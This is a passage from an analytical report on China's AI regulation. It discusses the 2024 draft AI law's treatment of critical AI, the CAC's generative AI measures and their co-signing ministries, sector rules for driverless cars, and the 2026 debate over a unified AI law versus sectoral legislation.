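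The health authorities are well placed to judge a model's effect on patients, but they have no special knowledge of how much computing power went into it. Article 62 does not specify whether they or a more technical regulator should identify critical AI. It provides only that "the State" organises the identification and announces the results. The coordination mechanism could do this, one ministry could do it for all the others, or each ministry could do it for its own field. In the last case, the same model could be classed as critical in hospitals but not in banks.

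The company has seven working days to register after receiving notice that its product is critical. The "department in charge of AI" then has 30 working days to record the registration or ask for more material. Article 53 does not require the company to stop selling the product while it waits. Registration is a much lighter requirement than the CASS permit, which a company would need before starting development.

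The draft leaves permission requirements to other laws (Article 49), and diagnostic software that counts as a medical device already needs approval from the medical device regulator. Under Article 72, anyone who uses AI in medical services must hold the proper licences and may treat the AI's decisions only as a reference, so a doctor still has to make the diagnosis.

The company's duties continue after registration. It must have a security management unit and tell the regulator who is responsible for it. At least once a year, the company or an outside firm must assess the product's security risks, and the company must report to the main oversight department (Article 54). Article 62 adds random tests, outside audits where necessary and emergency drills, which "the State" again organises.

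If something went wrong with the diagnostic software, the health authorities would probably investigate first. But the police might also claim the case if patient data leaked, and so might the CAC if the model produced prohibited content. The draft does not rank these agencies. China's general Administrative Penalty Law would help a little, because it bars a second fine for the same violation and gives the case to the agency that opened it first, though that agency might not understand diagnostic software.

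The gap in Article 62 could also affect patients who sue. Normally a provider is liable for harm if it failed to meet its legal obligations. For critical AI the burden of proof shifts, and the provider is liable unless it proves it was not at fault (Article 85). If the product contributed to a wrong diagnosis before anyone had classified it, a court would have to decide whether a product that fits Article 50 is critical from the start or only after the official notice, which could determine the outcome of the case.

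Some similar tools would fall outside the law because Article 95 excludes scientific research and free, open-source AI. Han defends the research exclusion by arguing that university laboratories could not easily meet the duties of a commercial developer, and would apply the law only once a product reaches third parties or the public. A hospital that trained a diagnostic model purely for a study would therefore have no duties under the law. The open-source exclusion is harder to apply. It is unclear whether a hospital that downloaded a free model and used it on patients would be bound even by the requirement to treat the output as a reference.

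### How far the labels "centralized" and "flexible" fit

Wang and colleagues describe the CASS model law as "centralized" and precautionary, and the 2024 draft as a "flexible, tiered system" that promotes innovation. They think the contrast reflects a tension between central control and governance by sector.

"Centralized" is accurate for the CASS text because it has a single authority. "Tiered" fits both drafts, since the CASS negative list also separates risky AI from the rest. The 2024 draft is more flexible about market entry because it creates no general AI permit. It also leaves more for lawmakers to decide later, including who coordinates the ministries.

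A company whose product counts as critical AI might not find the draft flexible, because the company would face yearly assessments, random tests, a heavier burden in court and several regulators with the power to search its offices. The draft also centralizes some functions through a national registration platform and a single evaluation framework.

Wang and colleagues recommend that China legislate in phases, leave room for each sector to adapt, and develop national standards gradually. This is closer to Zhang Linghan's step-by-step approach than to a powerful new office, even though Wang and colleagues appear to have links to the CASS text.

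## The arrangement in force: the CAC and the ministries without an AI law

China has no AI office and no coordination mechanism for AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* reported on 4 November 2026 that the country still had no national law devoted to AI. The CAC leads the drafting of rules for AI that people use online, and other departments co-sign them. Sector regulators supervise the AI in cars, hospitals and banks under laws they already enforce.

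### The generative AI rules of 2023

On 11 April 2023 the CAC published, in its own name, draft rules on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. In July the CAC and six other departments issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August. The other six were the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the state planning agency), the ministries for education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator.

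Webster and Zhou describe the revision as significant, and most of it favoured companies. The April draft required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final text calls for providers to take effective measures to make it more accurate. The final text also drops the three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content, and it exempts companies and institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The draft would have required a security assessment for every service offered to the public, but the final text requires one only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. It also removes the draft's fines of up to 100,000 yuan, although departments can still fine companies under existing laws.

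The order that accompanied the measures shows how the departments coordinated. The CAC led the drafting and adopted the measures at its own office meeting on 23 May, 13 days after public comments closed. The other six departments gave their consent, which was needed before the rules could be issued in all seven names. Those six may have been responsible for the softer text, since several of them have the job of promoting industry or research. The timing doesn't settle whether they were, because companies and scholars had also criticised the draft by 23 May.

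Article 16 of the final text divides supervision among eight kinds of authority, from cyberspace and education to the police and publishing, with each managing generative AI according to its own duties. The publishing authority is included although it did not sign the measures. National departments are also to write graded rules or guidance for generative AI in their own industries. The penalty clause of the April draft named the cyberspace departments first, but the final clause refers only to the "relevant" departments. A separate article makes the CAC alone responsible for having other bodies block foreign services that break the rules.

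The measures do not use 统筹协调 ("planning and coordinating"), the phrase that defines the CAC's coordinating role in other laws. The phrase appears in both earlier sets of CAC rules on AI. The Provisions on recommendation algorithms make the CAC responsible for planning and coordinating the governance of those services nationwide, and the Provisions on deep synthesis (synthetic media such as face swaps) use the same wording.

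| Rules on | In force since | Departments that signed with the CAC |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Industry ministry, police ministry, market regulator |
| Deep synthesis | January 2023 | Industry ministry, police ministry |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | NDRC, the education, science, industry and police ministries, broadcasting regulator |
| Labels for AI-generated content | September 2025 | Industry ministry, police ministry, broadcasting regulator |

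The CAC's formal position was therefore weaker in the generative AI measures, the rules that mattered most. The drafters may simply have relied on the coordination clauses in the cybersecurity and privacy laws. The CAC kept its lead in practice because services that can sway public opinion must still enter its algorithm registry. But nothing in the measures obliges a ministry to follow the CAC's direction on generative AI.

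### Services and products

The official titles of the CAC's rules support Han Xuzhi's point that the rules cover AI services but not products. The rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI all have the word "services" (服务) in their names. The CAC's authority concerns online content, and a company that sells surgical robots to hospitals does not publish any. The generative AI measures would probably not apply to such a robot even if it used a language model to interpret the surgeon's spoken commands.

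Several ministries regulate automated cars in the absence of an AI law. In November 2023 the industry, police, housing and transport ministries, but not the CAC, set up a pilot programme for highly automated vehicles on public roads. The industry ministry decides which models carmakers may produce, and the police enforce traffic law.

Lawmakers have since moved to regulate driverless cars by statute. On 25 August 2026 the NPC Standing Committee began its first reading of a revised Road Traffic Safety Law, whose new chapter on autonomous vehicles covers road use, violations and insurance. If a car broke a traffic rule while its autonomous driving function was on, the manufacturer or importer would have to deal with the violation, according to China Daily's *China proposes new safety rules for autonomous vehicles and electric bicycles* (2026). If the function was off, or the car had only driver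 assistance, the ordinary rules would apply.

Here a sector regulator can do what the CAC could not. The rule depends on a technical distinction between autonomous driving and driver assistance, and on a system of licences, fines and insurance that the traffic authorities already run. A general AI law could hardly cover every industry in this much detail.

Even so, the CAC has a part in regulating cars. In 2021 it issued rules on the data that vehicles collect, together with the NDRC and the industry, police and transport ministries. The traffic authorities therefore regulate how a driverless taxi drives, while the CAC and other agencies regulate its camera footage. If the taxi had a chatbot for passengers, the generative AI measures would probably cover that too. This division works as long as each problem clearly belongs to the car, the data or the chatbot, but an accident in which the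 footage is the main evidence would involve both the car and the data.

The courts have begun to deal with some of these disputes. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on cases involving AI, including autonomous driving. Under one article, if a party refuses without good reason to produce evidence it holds, the court may accept the other side's claim that the evidence is unfavourable to the party withholding it. Cheng (2026), in *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, sees the guidance as filling in for the missing AI law, because judges cannot turn a case away for lack of a statute. The guidance helps an injured passenger in a case against a carmaker but does not settle which regulator should have checked the car.

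### The AI law in official plans

The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing to send to the Standing Committee. The 2025 plan did not name the bill and mentioned only legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The Standing Committee's plans for 2025 and 2026 were equally general. Under the 2026 plan, the bodies concerned are to speed up research and drafting, and the Committee can schedule a review if circumstances allow.

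Wang Hongyu, an official in the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, had explained the caution at a conference in July 2024. According to the summary in Geopolitechs (2024), he thought China could lose its competitive position by worrying too much about safety, and proposed regulating in stages. Courts and lawmakers should first extend existing rules to new problems, such as the use of copyrighted works to train models. Local governments or the State Council could then regulate particular uses, as they had with connected cars, and "small, fast, and nimble" laws could deal with urgent problems. He thought a general AI law should cover only questions common to the whole field, because different uses need different rules for classifying risk, qualifying providers and assigning liability for harm.

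Geopolitechs predicted at the time that no AI law would pass for at least two or three years, and none has passed so far. Wang later expanded the speech into a journal article. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (April 2026) found both new priorities and continuity with earlier thinking in the article.

The State Council's 2026 plan, published on 11 May, was more ambitious. It called for faster "comprehensive" legislation on the healthy development of AI, according to *Legal Daily*'s *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). It also called for faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, so the government means to work on the general law and the specialised ones together. A State Council meeting on 29 June asked for a safety supervision system graded by risk and category, according to Xinhua's *国务院常务会议部署人工智能发展有关工作* (2026). The generative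 AI measures had told departments to write graded rules three years earlier, which suggests that much of this work remained undone.

On 31 July an NDRC spokesman said that the legislative process for the AI law would speed up, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). On 23 October the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, whose office is the CAC, issued a five-year plan for informatization that includes "basic" legislation on AI. The plan lists AI as one subject of internet legislation, alongside telecommunications and cybercrime, in a passage quoted in the *Beijing News* report *《国家信息化“十五五”规划》印发* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" law that would provide the main framework of the legal system for AI.

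By early December no official draft had appeared, and none of these statements named a future regulator. When the Standing Committee met in August, Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) listed more than ten bills on subjects from farmland to bankruptcy, but no AI law. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the Committee ratified an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at the session that ended on 6 November, but it reports no vote on a domestic AI law.

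Whoever drafts the law may influence the choice of regulator. The CAC's party office helped draft the privacy law, which gives the CAC a broad coordinating role. The CAC still drafts laws, and in July 2026 it published a bill against cyberbullying that covers abuse using AI, according to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026). Under the party commission's plan, the CAC would be a natural choice to draft the AI law as well. But the AI bill appeared in the State Council's plans, Geopolitechs describes the legislature's own commission as responsible for drafting it, and the NDRC speaks about it most often. The NDRC's main concern is economic growth, so a law drafted there might give the CAC a less prominent role.

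The amended Cybersecurity Law now covers AI at the level of national law. Since 1 January 2026, its Article 20 has committed the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision. In a newspaper article translated in Cowhig (2026), *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, Zou Xuegeng of China University of Political Science and Law says he thinks Article 20 puts into statute experience previously scattered among regulations, including the CAC's rules.

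That seems generous, since the sentence Zou quotes has "the state" as its subject and neither names a department nor gives companies a duty. Its place in the law may matter more than its content, because the same law makes the CAC the coordinator of cybersecurity work, and the CAC could plausibly claim to coordinate the security supervision of AI too. Its claim to the research and computing power mentioned in the same sentence would be much weaker, because those belong to other departments.

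### The case for going sector by sector

In the *Legal Daily* interview of July 2026, Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal researcher at the same academy as the team behind the CASS model law, defends China's present approach of regulating particular fields first and passing a unified law when conditions are ripe. Zhi argues that AI's uses vary so much between industries that a comprehensive law would end up with empty principles, while separate laws can be precise. Zhi adds that lawmakers could draw on court cases and local experiments when they write the later law.

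The new rules on cars and chatbots support the point about precision. The Supreme People's Court accepts that a chatbot's provider cannot foresee every prompt or check every answer, but expects the provider to act once a rights holder notifies it of an infringing output. Waiting for complaints would be dangerous with self-driving cars, where a fault in the brakes has to be fixed before anyone reports it, so someone who knows vehicles has to set the standard before the car is sold.

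Speed is a less convincing advantage. The generative AI rules took only four months from draft to enforcement, while no official draft of the national AI law has appeared in more than three years. But the CAC wrote those rules for every industry at once, and they were quick because departmental rules need no vote in the legislature. The sector statute on driverless cars, by contrast, reached its first reading almost three years after the pilot programme began. Departmental rules also carry less weight in court. The lawyer Zeng Lin explains in Zhong (2026), *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, that judges can use the generative AI measures to decide how careful a company should have been, but not as the direct basis for deciding whether it infringed copyright.

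Some problems also affect every sector. The labelling rules of 2025 require a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata, so that investigators can trace a fake from the tool that made it to the accounts that spread it. Zhong reports that in one case of false news from across the border, the labels helped a university team cut the time to trace those responsible from an average of 72 hours to 12. A single case is weak evidence, but the method depends on a common label and would fail if the education, broadcasting and finance regulators each designed their own.

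Zhi's conditions for a unified law are also hard to apply. Zhi argues that lawmakers should wait until they understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the existing rules work. AI changes every few months, so the first condition could justify waiting indefinitely. But Zhi wants to give algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment a higher legal rank within three to five years. That would strengthen the CAC's registry without requiring a new regulator.

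### Gaps and duplicate reviews

The main objection to the arrangement is that nobody knows exactly who is responsible. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei see this as a reason for a national law. Zhong likewise warns that when each department legislates for its own field, risks that span several fields can fall into a "governance gap" (治理鸿沟).

The enforcement cases that Zhong describes do not fit this warning well. In August 2025 prosecutors in Shanghai discovered that a company's model would generate insulting pictures of soldiers. In September the police found that a training-data supplier had processed people's faces without the required privacy assessment, and punished it. In both cases an authority other than the CAC noticed the problem. Overlap can be useful because one agency may catch what another misses. Gaps are harder to document, since a harm that no department handles leaves no case file.

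The evidence of duplication is better. In October 2026 Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes published another draft AI law written by scholars. Scholars told Caixin that the draft responds to companies' complaints about repeated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms (*浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界*, 2026). This fits Cheng Ying's 2024 account of overlapping evaluations and ethics reviews. The industry ministry has since begun organising ethics reviews in several cities, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) finds that enforcement has intensified because of the labelling requirements and new sector-specific rules.

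Rules on training data come from several bodies. The generative AI measures make providers responsible for the lawful origin of their data, and the police can punish them for misusing personal information in it. The Supreme People's Court's guidance generally allows companies to train models on personal information that is already lawfully public, within reasonable limits and unless the person has clearly refused. On 26 November 2026, the National Data Administration published draft opinions with twelve measures on data for AI. They would apply data property rights to training, encourage companies to pay for data and clarify liability when data changes hands, according to Xinhua's *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026). These texts may be compatible, but companies have no single office to ask and must work that out for themselves.

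Dai Xin of Peking University, the other scholar in the *Legal Daily* interview, proposes a remedy that would not require a new agency. Dai wants an AI law to state who has the power to decide each kind of question and by what procedure. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), an English version of the interview, omits this proposal. Under it, the traffic authorities could keep regulating driverless cars and the CAC could keep regulating chatbots, and companies would know which department to follow when two disagree. It would also require lawmakers to decide whether the CAC may overrule a ministry, which the cybersecurity and privacy laws have left open.
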